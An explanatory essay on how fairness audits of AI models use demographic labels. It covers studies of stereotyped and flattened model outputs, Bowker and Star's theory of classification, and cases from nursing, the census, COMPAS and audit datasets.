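On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It gave the example of a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, but did not name Gemini. It told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

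The order lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as an objectionable practice. This covers the kind of adjustment Google made, but it could also discourage useful corrections. The image generators in Lee and colleagues' audit depicted 93% of American doctors as men, when the real figure was 62%. Moving that share towards 62% would make the pictures more accurate, but a nervous vendor might still regard it as manipulation. The order includes no criteria for telling a correction from a distortion, and anyone trying to tell them apart would need labels and a reference population, as an auditor does.

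The policy works through government purchasing, so it does not bind developers who don't sell to the government. OMB issued its guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Contracts are to include the two principles, and a vendor that loses a contract for breaking them may have to pay for removing its model. Vendors can show neutrality by disclosing documents such as evaluations and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), so agencies don't have to count people.

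### Two generators with the same share of women

Suppose two image generators each draw 100 American doctors, and raters label 38 in each set as women, which matches the workforce. A count of labels gives both generators a perfect score, even if one drew 38 different women and the other drew the same woman 38 times.

Adding race labels may not expose B. If its one woman looks White, B can match the profession's 63% White share by also drawing 25 White men and 37 men of other races. It then has the right proportions of women and White doctors, but no Black, Asian or Latino women. An auditor who combined race with gender would notice that, but B could pass even this test by drawing the same woman of each race over and over.

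To detect the repetition, an auditor has to compare the pictures with each other. The usual method is to have software turn each output into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar outputs get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings **a** and **b** is

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The auditor then averages this over all the pairs. A set of *n* outputs has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 38 women make 703.

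The figures below are invented. For both generators, the assumed average similarity is 0.40 between two men and 0.30 between a man and a woman.

| Measure | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women | 38% | 38% |
| Average similarity between women | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Average similarity across all 100 pictures | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The gap is 0.60 among pairs of women but only about 0.09 across the whole set, because pairs of women make up 14% of all pairs. The auditor therefore needs the labels to find the women before measuring how much they vary.

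### What average similarity misses

Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, applied this measure to text. In July 2023 they had the model then behind ChatGPT write 52,000 very short texts, such as biographies and horror stories, about African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. Each prompt produced 500 texts, which form 124,750 pairs. Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. The texts about racial minorities dealt more often with hardship, but this did not fully explain the result. They were still more alike when the researchers compared only texts about hardship, or only texts about other things.

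The result for gender was much weaker, with texts about women only 0.037 standard deviations more alike than texts about men. Among Asian and White Americans, the direction of the gender difference depended on the embedding model. An auditor who used only one model could have reported a gender bias that reversed with another model.

An average similarity score can also hide clusters of near-identical outputs. Suppose a model writes 100 biographies of Black women, 50 of them identical stories about a nurse and 50 identical stories about a singer. If a pair of identical stories scores 1 and a nurse story paired with a singer story scores 0, the average across all pairs is 0.495. A hundred different biographies, each moderately similar to every other, could have the same average. Grouping the outputs by similarity and reading a few from each group would show the difference.

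Low similarity isn't necessarily good either. Pictures of one woman against 38 backgrounds may score as varied, and so may gibberish. The measure also needs a comparison with real people. If a model's texts about Korean grandmothers are more alike than its texts about Americans in general, people in the narrower group may simply have more in common.

### Comparing models with the people they imitate

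Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, made that comparison. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would, for example a White person imitating a Black person. The researchers also instructed four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to speak from the perspective of each identity. They collected 100 answers from each source for each question and group. The questions included what it is like to belong to the group, political topics such as immigration, and whether a message was offensive.

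On nearly every measure, all four models gave less varied answers than people did. When the researchers sorted answers onto a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three points. When asked about life as a non-binary person, models often described how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns. Non-binary participants gave more varied answers. One used both "he" and "they", and another described disputes over who "qualifies" as non-binary.

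The models also sometimes gave answers that resembled outsiders' imitations of a group more than members' own answers. The researchers compared the answers from four models on six measures, making 24 comparisons per identity. On the question about life in the group, answers given as a White person were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons, compared with 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When the subject was immigration, GPT-4, speaking as someone with impaired vision, mentioned that it could not see crowds at the border. The effect did not appear in tasks such as judging offensive messages, where identity made little difference to the answers.

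Wang and colleagues argue that both problems come from how developers train models. Most online text does not state its author's identity. When a phrase such as "a blind person" appears, the writer may well not be blind, so the model learns what outsiders say about the group. This fits the results for White people, who seldom mention their own race. Wang and colleagues also argue that training rewards a model for predicting likely text, which discourages a wide range of answers.

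That second part is less convincing as stated. Suppose that 60% of writers answer a question with A and 40% with B, and that a model gives A the probability *p*. The standard training penalty averages

−0.6 ln *p* − 0.4 ln(1 − *p*)

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.67, when *p* is 0.6. A model that gave A a probability of 99% would have a penalty of about 1.85. So in this simple case, a model is penalised less for keeping the minority's answer. The flattening must come partly from something else, such as which texts mention a group by name, or the later training that teaches models to follow instructions. All four models had some of this later training, and Wang and colleagues suspect it is a cause in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

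They also tried remedies. Giving a model a name such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of the label "Black man" often brought its answers closer to those of Black participants, though not in every model, and helped less for White identities. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random, did not solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 used as many unusual words as people did, but only because it had begun to write nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's did.

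A researcher who only wants a wide range of ideas may not need demographic labels. Invented personal details, such as a cat named George, generally produced at least as much range as the labels did. The labels also led to clichés. In reply to a friend's post, GPT-4 wrote "Hey girl!" as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" as a White man.

### Whom a demographic prompt helps

The models in that study date from 2023. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested 23 newer models on a different task, using 43,402 ratings from 971 people who had judged short texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness. Each model predicted how likely each point on a five-point scale was, first without any information about the rater and then with a profile such as "Black" or "woman". The researchers measured whether adding the profile moved the prediction closer to the ratings that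 people in that group had given.

They compared whole distributions because an average can conceal disagreement. Four men and four women rated how offensive they found one comment about abortion law, and both groups had the same average. The men all chose points near the middle, while two of the women found it not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. Given a woman's profile, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model assigned a probability of 84% to "not offensive at all".

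Eleven of the models were base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. Profiles improved the predictions of ten of them, and on average helped for every racial and gender group. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, profiles helped five, made no difference to two and hurt the other five. On average, they moved these models' predictions closer to the ratings of White annotators and men, but further from those of women and of Black and Asian annotators. The loss was largest for Black annotators, whose ratings were predicted better with no information about the rater than with the correct label.

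The table shows why, using the offensiveness ratings. It lists each group's real difference from the average rating, in points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the change the profile caused. The groups that found the texts most offensive come first.

| Profile | Real difference | Change in base models | Change in instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +5.2 | +0.5 | +8.0 |
| Man | +0.6 | −4.4 | −0.4 |
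| Woman | +0.3 | −2.6 | +3.9 |
| Asian | −0.3 | −3.1 | +1.0 |
| White | −1.8 | −7.0 | −2.6 |

Women rated the texts almost exactly as the average annotator did, but the instruction-tuned models behaved as if women took offence more easily. The models also exaggerated a real difference in Black annotators' ratings. This is the best evidence so far that a model's response to a demographic label can reflect an expectation about the group, and that instruction tuning can make this worse.

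This result does not show that base models understand groups better. The changes in their ratings match the real differences poorly, and their ratings moved by only half a point for Black annotators. The models started out rating texts as too offensive, so almost any decrease improved their score, as Occhipinti and colleagues acknowledge. The tuning was also general instruction training, and there is no sign that developers were trying to satisfy an audit.

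### How the wording of a prompt changes the portrait

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write self-descriptions and social media profiles for 15 combinations of race and gender. They measured variety by the average distance between pairs of answers. Answers for non-binary characters varied least, and those for men were among the most varied. Although every prompt was in English, models responded in another language in up to 10.5% of answers for Hispanic characters, compared with at most 0.8% for other groups.

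Telling a model "You are a Hispanic woman" tended to produce more stereotyped answers than giving it a surname with a title, or a short interview in which the character states her race and gender. But names can cause other errors. Given a surname common among Black Americans, one model invented a history enthusiast from Paris.

The groups ranked differently on a survey test. The models' answers to opinion questions were closest to those of real Americans for Black characters and furthest for White ones. A model can therefore stereotype a group's self-descriptions and still predict its opinions relatively well. Lutz and colleagues warn against relying on the numerical measures without reading the outputs.

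*Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) examined which subjects four models brought up in everyday situations when only the character's identity changed. Asked about the holidays, one model playing a cisgender man (one who is not transgender) described a small family gathering. Playing a gay man, it described an aunt asking whether his boyfriend was "just a friend". Either answer would be fine alone, but across thousands of answers the queer characters kept returning to pronouns, discrimination and conflict. Simulated doctors disproportionately talked to queer patients about sexual health and transition.

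The researchers then removed all the identity terms and asked LGBTQ+ annotators to guess who was speaking. An estimated 38% of the queer characters' texts from Google's Gemma and 74% of those from Llama still clearly revealed the character's identity. In the recommendation letters, by contrast, many topics were shared across letters for queer students, students described as straight or cisgender, and students with no such label. The first two groups differed from the unlabeled letters by about the same amount, so mentioning any label seems to have caused much of the remaining difference. The letters also show that a model can be given a student's identity without making it the subject of the letter.

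### When simulated people replace real ones

A uniform portrait of a group does most damage when someone uses it as data. Wang and colleagues note that companies already sell simulated research participants, and that researchers have published studies in favour of replacing people with models. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared five models' ratings of 50 identity groups with ratings from 193 people. The models rated groups such as Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than people did, and White, heterosexual, cisgender men more positively. The models' accuracy was also uneven, and every model fell below a four-fifths threshold for race, disability and several other characteristics. American guidelines apply the same fraction to hiring tests.

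Simulated answers can also look more reliable than they are. With 1,000 answers, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. A researcher can easily generate 100,000 answers and reduce the margin to about 0.3 points, but no more people have taken part. If the model leaves out a minority view within the group, the extra answers will make it look certain that nobody in the group holds that view.

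Suppose a firm asks a model what blind customers want, designs its products around the answers, and stops interviewing blind people. Its records would then agree with the model because they would contain only the model's answers. This would be convergence of the kind Bowker and Star describe for schizophrenia. Nobody has shown a firm going through this whole sequence, and Bowker and Star doubt that such a cycle can ever close completely, since people keep behaving in ways the scheme did not predict. But someone has to keep consulting those people to notice the mismatch. Wang and colleagues could tell that the models' non-binary characters were too alike only because they had also asked non-binary people.

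## Whether the theory transfers from state categories to vendor labels

Governments and international bodies set the categories in Bowker and Star's best-known cases, but companies and research teams write many of the labels in fairness audits. Someone who wants to apply the theory to those labels could argue in four steps:

1. Whoever fixes a set of categories makes choices that favour some points of view and hide others.
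2. The labels in a fairness audit are a fixed set of categories.
3. The people whom the labels describe have no say in them.
4. An audit's results therefore carry those choices, and can wrong people who fit the labels badly.

Only the first step comes directly from Bowker and Star. The first two steps are enough to show that somebody's choices affect the results. The third matters because people have less reason to feel wronged by a category they helped write.

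### Categories built into office software

Bowker and Star give an example of how a choice can become invisible. Two clerks enter records in a large medical database. One regards abortion as a crime and leaves it out, while the other regards it as a routine procedure and includes it. Suppose each clerk handles the records of 100 abortions. Someone who later uses the database to tell a court how common abortion is will find 100 cases instead of 200, and no sign that the clerks disagreed.

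One can accept this and still think categories do little harm as long as people treat them as tools and not as a full description of the world. The computer scientist Terry Winograd took roughly this view in a 1990s dispute with Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto.

They disagreed about The Coordinator, a message program that Winograd had developed with Fernando Flores. Senders chose from a short list what kind of act each message was, such as a request or a promise. They then wrote the message and entered how it related in time to earlier and later ones. The program tracked these commitments and warned users when one might break down. Winograd and Flores took the categories from speech act theory, the philosophical study of what people do by saying things.

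Suchman (1993) argued in *Do Categories Have Politics?* that this design carried "an agenda of discipline and control" over the people who worked in an organisation. Someone who might have preferred to stay vague had to declare an intention, and the program stored it where colleagues could later hold them to it. Suchman compared the users with teenagers studied by the sociologist Harvey Sacks. Adults classified them as "teenagers", and some responded with a category of their own, "hotrodder". They decided among themselves who counted as one, and judged each other's cars and clothes accordingly.

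Suchman also cited field reports that people used some parts of The Coordinator and ignored others. This somewhat weakens her argument, because a scheme that people can ignore does not discipline them much.

Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, compared the program to bookkeeping. His grandfather started a small business and kept the takings in his pocket. This worked with an employee or two, but a larger business needed written records for its owner and the tax authorities. Firms also needed shared accounting rules to match their accounts with one another. Winograd denied that he and Flores had tried to describe all human communication, and pointed out that a notation for dance does not stop anyone from discussing a dance in other terms.

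He also conceded that explicit categories suit some kinds of work better than others, and that the software had done much better with engineering changes at a large manufacturer than with researchers at a telecommunications laboratory. He acknowledged that designers can only succeed if the people whose work they represent take part, and that it is dangerous to believe that any representation captures everything that matters to the people in a situation.

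In her reply, *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) agreed that categories can enable people as well as constrain them, and that only evidence about a particular scheme can show which it does. She objected to designers who think they know better than an organisation's members which categories are good for those members. In her reading, The Coordinator mainly reflected managers' concerns, but its designers presented it as universal. She acknowledged that she had analysed what the designers wrote and had not studied the program in use.

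The exchange therefore doesn't show that The Coordinator harmed anyone, but it does make the first step more precise. Winograd's bookkeeping argument is a good defence of shared audit labels, because auditors need common categories to compare two hiring tools, but it doesn't settle who should choose those labels. The people in an audit also have less control than The Coordinator's users, who could at least pick the least bad option from a list they disliked. A person whose race an auditor infers from a surname usually never sees the label.

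### Short-lived benchmarks and unwritten categories

Bowker and Star studied schemes that had lasted for decades. A benchmark for AI models may last only a few years before models do so well on it that developers stop using it, so audit labels may not become fixed in the same way.

However, a list of labels can outlive the benchmark that used it. Majumdar and colleagues took a sixth of their test for detecting bias from BBQ, which had taken its categories largely from American employment law. Anyone who reuses their test will inherit some of those categories, even if nobody runs BBQ again. The objection is stronger for labels that one team invents for one paper and nobody else adopts. An auditor who wants to know how entrenched a label is should look at the age of the list, not the benchmark's.

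A better objection is that people can contest an explicit label more easily than a category that a model has learned for itself. For example, *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) describes how Facebook let advertisers in the United States choose audiences by "ethnic affinity", with the options African American, Hispanic and Asian American. Facebook assigned these labels based on users' activity, such as the pages and posts they engaged with, rather than asking for their race. Its representatives insisted that affinity was not the same as race.

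The news organisation ProPublica found that advertisers could use the feature to hide housing advertisements from these groups, a practice the Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids. The federal housing secretary ordered an investigation, and Facebook withdrew the feature. The explicit labels had helped journalists see what advertisers could do. But later research that Benthall and Haynes cite found that advertisers could still discriminate on Facebook without the feature, intentionally or not. This discrimination would have been harder for a critic to find, because no menu listed the groups.

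In *Unsupervised by any other name*, Bechmann and Bowker (2019) argue that researchers need to find the points at which human knowledge enters work that looks automatic. They examine how people apply machine learning to social media data, and question the impression that unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns in unlabelled data, avoids human categories.

Suppose an analyst has data on four users and asks a program to sort them into two groups, so that users with similar values on two measures end up in the same group.

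| User | Spanish-language video per week | Messages per day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 hours | 10 |
| B | 0 hours | 50 |
| C | 8 hours | 10 |
| D | 8 hours | 50 |

If the analyst enters the video time in hours, A is 8 units from C and 40 units from B. The program puts A with C and B with D, which separates people who send few messages from people who send many. If the analyst enters the time in minutes, A is 480 units from C and still 40 from B. The program then puts A with B and C with D, and one group contains everyone who watches Spanish-language video. An advertiser could use that group as a rough substitute for "Hispanic", though nobody created that label.

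Analysts usually rescale their data to avoid this problem, but rescaling is also a choice, as are the number of groups and the information they include. So the objection is right that written labels are easier to contest. That gives auditors a reason to prefer them over learned labels, but it doesn't show that written labels are free of hidden choices.

### How nurses classified their own work

The third step, that the people described have no say, is false for some of Bowker and Star's own cases. The clearest example is the Nursing Interventions Classification (NIC), which nursing researchers at the University of Iowa began building because hospitals kept little record of what nurses did.

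Bowker, Star and Spasser report in *Classifying Nursing Work* that accountants frequently included the cost of nursing in the price of the room. One nurse told the researchers, "I am not a bed!" Nurses' notes were also the first records hospitals got rid of when a patient left. According to a 1990 textbook on medical records, some hospitals moved the notes from the patient's file to less accessible storage, then destroyed them once the time limit for lawsuits had passed.

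Nurses had also contributed to the gap. Many disliked paperwork because it took time away from patients, and nurses wrote few care plans, although official bodies required them. This mattered more as hospitals moved to computers, because managers could not easily count, reward or defend work that the new systems did not record.

Joanne McCloskey and Gloria Bulechek led the Iowa team. They began with a preliminary list of what nurses do and refined it with surveys, focus groups and a large network of nurses who tried out the categories and suggested new ones. The original version had 336 interventions in 26 classes, which the team grouped into six domains. Each intervention had a name, a definition, a set of activities and a short reading list. "Cough Enhancement", for example, covered activities that help a patient breathe. The team added more than 50 interventions after 1992.

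Some parts of nursing were hard to fit into this form. The list included humour, because nurses use it to help patients, but it is difficult to say when a joke counts as an intervention or how an insurer should pay for it. "Culture Brokerage" means helping a patient and a hospital from different cultures understand each other. Before it could go on the list, one member of the team had to get it into the research literature as something nurses already did.

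Nurses at one of the hospitals that tested the scheme and its new computer system said it was like arriving in a different foreign country every day, and that they had gone from experts to novices. The nursing theorist William Cody complained in an open letter that the team had adopted the language of a single school of thought and was excluding earlier theorists. The team replied that nursing had moved beyond those theorists' models. The team set aside much of what nurses had written in the past to stop hospitals from erasing present-day nursing, a strategy Bowker and colleagues call "clearance".

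Visibility also had risks. A detailed list of tasks lets managers monitor nurses more closely, and managers may be tempted to give the tasks that look unskilled to cheaper staff. The list can also replace a nurse's judgement with a fixed procedure. Knowing this, the team standardised the interventions but left nurses free to decide which activities to carry out within each one. Bowker and colleagues describe surveillance and lost discretion as dangers, and wrote that it was still uncertain what nurses would lose by becoming more visible. They do not report that either danger had happened, although people sometimes say that nurses gave up their independence in return for recognition.

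The nursing case shows that people sometimes have a say in the categories that describe them, but also that they may disagree with one another about those categories. University researchers led the project and a wide network of nurses contributed to it, yet Cody and the nurses at one test hospital still complained about it.

### Who gains from a multiracial option

The American dispute over mixed race in the census raises the same problem. Multiracial families campaigned for a change that many civil rights groups opposed. Both sides included people the categories described, so officials could not satisfy everyone by listening to "the people affected".

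Recognizing one group can reduce another group's count. Suppose a town has 200 residents who identify only as Black and 50 others who have one Black and one White parent, and the census form lets people tick only one box. If all 50 choose "Black", the census counts 250 Black residents. If the form has a separate "multiracial" box and all 50 choose it, the count falls to 200. A civil rights group that uses the count to argue for a school or a voting district can then cite a fifth fewer people, although the town's population hasn't changed.

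OMB let people tick several boxes instead of adding a single multiracial box. This preserved more information, because a statistician can report, for example, 200 people who are Black alone or 250 who are Black alone or in combination. Respondents can describe themselves more fully, but somebody else still decides which total to use. An auditor who receives such data has to make the same decision, and few readers will notice it.

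The third step is therefore too strong. A more accurate version is that people have a say when they are organised and can reach whoever controls the list. The nurses had university posts and a professional network, and the multiracial families could march on Washington because they knew which government had written the form. The people a vendor labels often have neither advantage. The Bengali readers in the Massachusetts suburb could reach the library's vendor only through their library, and Facebook removed its affinity labels after pressure from journalists and a government department. On this point, the theory may fit vendor labels better than it fits many official ones.

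### Discrimination that nobody can count

Benthall and Haynes illustrate the fourth step, that an audit's results reflect the choices behind its labels. Journalists found that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for White ones. The race labels came from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, which had listed 343 cases as "Other". Researchers argued at length about the algorithm and its error rates, but largely ignored how the sheriff's office had decided each defendant's race. Benthall and Haynes recommend that any dataset with racial labels record who assigned each label, when, and in what circumstances.

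But without any racial labels, nobody could have found the difference in error rates. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, by Andrus and Villeneuve, gives an example from the United States early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but state and local authorities frequently left it out. These omissions largely obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were until the data improved.

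According to Andrus and Villeneuve, lawyers also often advise companies not to collect demographic data, because a company that discovers discrimination and has no plan to fix it may be exposed to lawsuits. As a result, a company usually releases a product and makes a hasty repair after individuals report an outrageous failure, while less conspicuous discrimination can continue unnoticed.

Benthall and Haynes see a dilemma for designers. A system that ignores race will learn from an unequal society and reproduce its inequality, but one that uses racial categories, even to make outcomes fairer, helps to entrench them. They regard these categories as unequal by definition, since governments and others created them to rank people. They also describe a cycle in which people assign someone a race, and institutions and neighbours then sort people by race into different places, schools and jobs.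 These offer unequal opportunities, and the unequal results seem to confirm that the racial categories are real.

They propose to break the cycle at the sorting stage. Their starting point is a standard measure of segregation between two groups across a city's neighbourhoods:

*D* = ½ Σ |*wᵢ*/*W* − *bᵢ*/*B*|

Here *wᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the numbers of White and Black residents in neighbourhood *i*, and *W* and *B* are the totals for the city. Suppose that a city has two neighbourhoods:

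| Neighbourhood | White residents | Share of White total | Black residents | Share of Black total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 | 80% | 100 | 25% |
| South | 200 | 20% | 300 | 75% |

*D* is (0.55 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.55, so 55% of either group would have to move for the two groups to be spread the same way. Total variation distance in a representation audit is calculated the same way. Merging North and South into one district would reduce *D* to 0.

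The formula needs racial labels, which Benthall and Haynes want to avoid. They suggest that a program find the lines along which a population is actually segregated, using data on people's appearance, social class and national origin, together with where they live or whom they know. Designers would then require a system to treat the resulting groups similarly. The groups could change as the population changed, and a designer would not have to apply American categories in another country.

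The proposal resolves part of the dilemma, because a developer could reduce the effects of segregation without giving anyone an official race. But somebody still has to decide which features of appearance to record and how much weight to give them against income, the kind of decision that changed the groups in the example of the four users. The method may also need more personal information, including data from photographs, than a form with racial checkboxes. And it doesn't answer Hanna and colleagues' objection that auditors need the existing categories to detect discrimination. The method looks more useful as an addition to racial labels than as a replacement.

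Andrus and Villeneuve's concerns apply whichever labels a company uses. For individuals, they list loss of privacy, misclassification, and unexpected uses of their data. A record of someone's race or sexuality can help a company check for discrimination, but it can also help someone discriminate in hiring, advertising or prices. For groups, they warn that companies may expand surveillance in the name of fairness, misrepresent what belonging to a group means, and take over the power to define what counts as unfair. They don't conclude that nobody should collect such data.

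The fourth step is still true, but these arguments limit it. An audit can wrong people who fit its labels badly, usually by leaving them out and only rarely through anything like torque. Refusing to label anyone can also wrong people, often the ones the audit would have helped. A critic of a set of labels therefore has to compare it with a better set or with the consequences of having none.

### Boundary objects and unequal partners

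Two groups can share a label without one imposing its view on the other. Bowker and Star use the term "boundary object" for something that several communities use in different ways but still recognise as the same thing. The idea came from Star and James Griesemer's study of a museum where amateur birdwatchers and professional biologists both worked with dead birds. The specimens meant very different things to the two groups, but they could cooperate because they were using the same birds.

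A boundary object has a loose common meaning and a stricter meaning within each community. Classifications can be boundary objects, and Bowker and Star mention a classification of soils that scientists made to satisfy both geologists and botanists. If several communities come to take an object for granted, however, Bowker and Star call it a standard instead, and others may not take people who question it seriously.

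Bowker and Star also limit the concept of boundary objects, which they consider most useful for "cooperative and relatively equal situations". They say that imposed standards, force and deception have a somewhat different structure. Boundary objects come out of lasting cooperation, in which no community has to accept another's categories as natural.

This limit matters for vendor labels because the parties to a label are seldom all equal. A library and its bookseller are fairly close to equal. The library pays, can choose another supplier, and in Baker & Taylor's tool could exclude a title from a category. The vendor can use "Indigenous" to recommend books, a librarian can use it to plan purchases, and an administrator can use it in a report to the town. For these three, the label is much like a boundary object.

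A Mandan reader, by contrast, can't adjust the label for her own purposes and may not know it exists, even though it is supposed to show how well the library represents people like her. Calling the label a boundary object would make the arrangement sound more cooperative than it is. Facebook's affinity labels were even more one-sided, since the company and its advertisers used them to decide what other people would see.

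One way to apply the idea of a boundary object is to ask whether each party can adapt the label to its own needs while the others keep using it. If a vendor's customers can adapt the label but the people it describes can't, it is a boundary object for the customers and an imposed category for the people described.

### State and vendor schemes compared

Official categories and vendor labels differ in how much force lies behind them and in what people can do about them.

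| | State schemes | Vendor schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Ranges from a census that lets people choose their boxes to apartheid, where a label decided where they could live | Rarely compels anyone directly, but may affect what people see or whether anyone notices that software rejected them |
| Right of appeal | Sometimes written into law, though few South African applicants succeeded | Depends on the product, and often belongs to the customer and not the person described |
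| Disclosure | Usually published, though officials may also apply unwritten tests | Ranges from OverDrive's full list of subject codes to criteria that customers cannot see |
| Ease of exit | Difficult without leaving the country | Fairly easy for a customer, but hard for someone who does not know about the label |
| Speed of change | Slow, with long notice and public argument | Potentially immediate, with or without notice |

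State categories and vendor labels differ most in coercion. No vendor could have separated Sandra Laing from her family, and an account of audit labels that relies on apartheid examples will exaggerate the danger. But state classification isn't necessarily coercive. Someone who fills in an American census form has more control over their racial label than someone whose race a company guesses.

Vendor labels are harder to appeal than state categories. A South African who disputed a classification under apartheid knew what it was and which board to write to, even if the board was likely to refuse. In the European Union, people can ask a company to correct inaccurate personal data, but this helps only if they know that the company has labelled them. This right doesn't cover a reader's objection to the label on a library book, because the label isn't data about the reader.

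Customers can switch vendors, which seems to be the main advantage of vendor labels over state categories, but a job applicant doesn't choose the employer's software or its auditor. Competition also protects people less when many products rely on the same service or the same old list of labels. For example, a library that left Ingram might find that its new supplier also put everyone from the Cherokee to the Mandan under "Indigenous".

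Whether a quick change to a category helps depends on who wants it. American agencies have until 2029 to adopt the racial categories that OMB approved in 2024, while Facebook could withdraw its affinity labels as soon as it decided to. Quick changes help when a label is plainly harmful, but they also let a company drop a category before the people who rely on it can object. An auditor comparing two years' figures may also unknowingly compare different groups. OMB's procedure is slow partly because it lets people argue about the categories first.

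State and vendor classification schemes also combine. New York City requires employers to commission private audits that use federal categories, and British police search a national database with a commercial company's face recognition software. If that software wrongly matches a woman to a suspect, she can't switch to another supplier, and the police officer who questions her has powers that no vendor has. In a case like this, an auditor learns more from asking how the label affects a person than from asking whether a government or a company wrote it.

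## How to evaluate representation with categories that can be revised

Auditors who need categories can still use ones that are easy to question and change. Bowker and Star's three criteria for designing such categories are to leave room for ambiguity, to keep the voices of the people involved retrievable, and to watch who ends up under "other". Bowker and Star had large information systems in mind, so an auditor has to work out what each criterion means for a set of labels.

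### The three criteria in an audit

Bowker and Star want designers to leave some terms open to more than one definition, because a scheme always serves several groups. An auditor can do this by allowing an output to have several labels and by recording doubt. If two raters think a face looks Latino and a third thinks it looks White, the auditor can record two thirds Latino and one third White instead of only the majority label. *HumaniBench* (2025), a benchmark of about 32,000 test items for models that handle images, lets annotators mark an attribute as unknown and instructs them not to guess. Its designers also state that the labels record how people look to others, not how they identify.

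Voices are retrievable if a later user can learn who made a category, who applied it and what the people it describes said. Bowker and Star worry that when a scheme is hidden in software, nobody seems responsible for it and the public cannot help change it. An auditor can keep the labelling rules, a record of the raters' disagreements, each version of the category list and people's original words.

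A study can easily lose the words people use to describe themselves. For *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026), 30 people evaluated edited portraits. They had reported their ethnicity to Prolific, the company that recruited them, but the paper gives one simplified category for each: 17 White, eight Black, two Mixed, two Other and one Asian. A reader cannot tell how the two "Other" participants would describe themselves.

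An auditor can track who ends up under "other" by counting residual cases by cause, reading them, and adding a label for any group the list has plainly missed. *FairLens* (2026), a benchmark for models that might help with high-stakes decisions, takes its five race labels (White, Black, Asian, Indian and Other) from UTKFace, an older collection of face images. Its designers chose not to infer any further labels, which avoids new guesses but means nobody can use the benchmark to find out who the "Other" people are.

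The criteria can conflict. Keeping people's exact words may expose them, a risk that Bowker and Star also saw for the nurses.

### Documenting racial categories

In *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, Mickel (2024) proposes a form called CIRCSheets, on which developers answer 25 questions about their racial categories. Developers explain why they chose the categories, who decided each person's race, whether a person can have more than one, and which community members they consulted. Mickel checked the form by talking with academics in Black studies, Latinx studies and sociology.

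Mickel then filled in the form for the COMPAS data on criminal defendants and could not answer about half of the questions. For example, she couldn't tell from the available documents how people of mixed race were classified. A half-completed form is still useful, because the next researcher can learn from it what the data can't show. Mickel points out that nobody can use these data to study bias against Middle Eastern defendants, who are probably listed as "Caucasian".

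Mickel also trained six simple models to predict reoffending, each on a different selection of racial groups. Overall accuracy stayed between 67.4% and 68.0%, but the false positive rate for Black defendants (the share of those who did not reoffend whom the model predicted would) ranged from 34.8% to 41.6%.

This is weaker evidence about labels than it looks. The two lowest rates came from models trained without any Black defendants, on versions of "non-White" that contained only Hispanic people or Hispanic and "Other" people. The experiment therefore shows that which people a broad label includes affects the results, not that renaming a group changes a model. Some of the other differences are tiny. Accuracy for Hispanic defendants ranged from 61.8% to 64.7%, but the percentages imply that the test included only about 102 of them, so the highest and lowest results differ by three people.

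The form takes little effort if developers fill it in while they collect the data, but it is much harder to complete afterwards. It records choices without improving them, and Mickel expects it to help less if people treat it as one more item on a checklist.

### Asking the people in the pictures

Sony's AI researchers took a far more expensive approach. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, a collection of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, meant for testing software that analyses images. The people photographed agreed to this use, were to be paid at least the local minimum wage, and supplied most of the labels themselves. They can withdraw at any time and keep the money, and Sony promises to replace their pictures as far as it can.

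The team asked for pronouns instead of gender, because people are more likely to share their pronouns publicly. It asked for ancestry instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries. People could choose several ancestries, and the analysis counts each person under every ancestry they chose.

Sony still chose the listed options. People could write their own answers, but these appear in the published data only as "Not Listed". This protects privacy, but it also puts people who did not fit the options back into a residual category and prevents outsiders from using their answers to improve the list.

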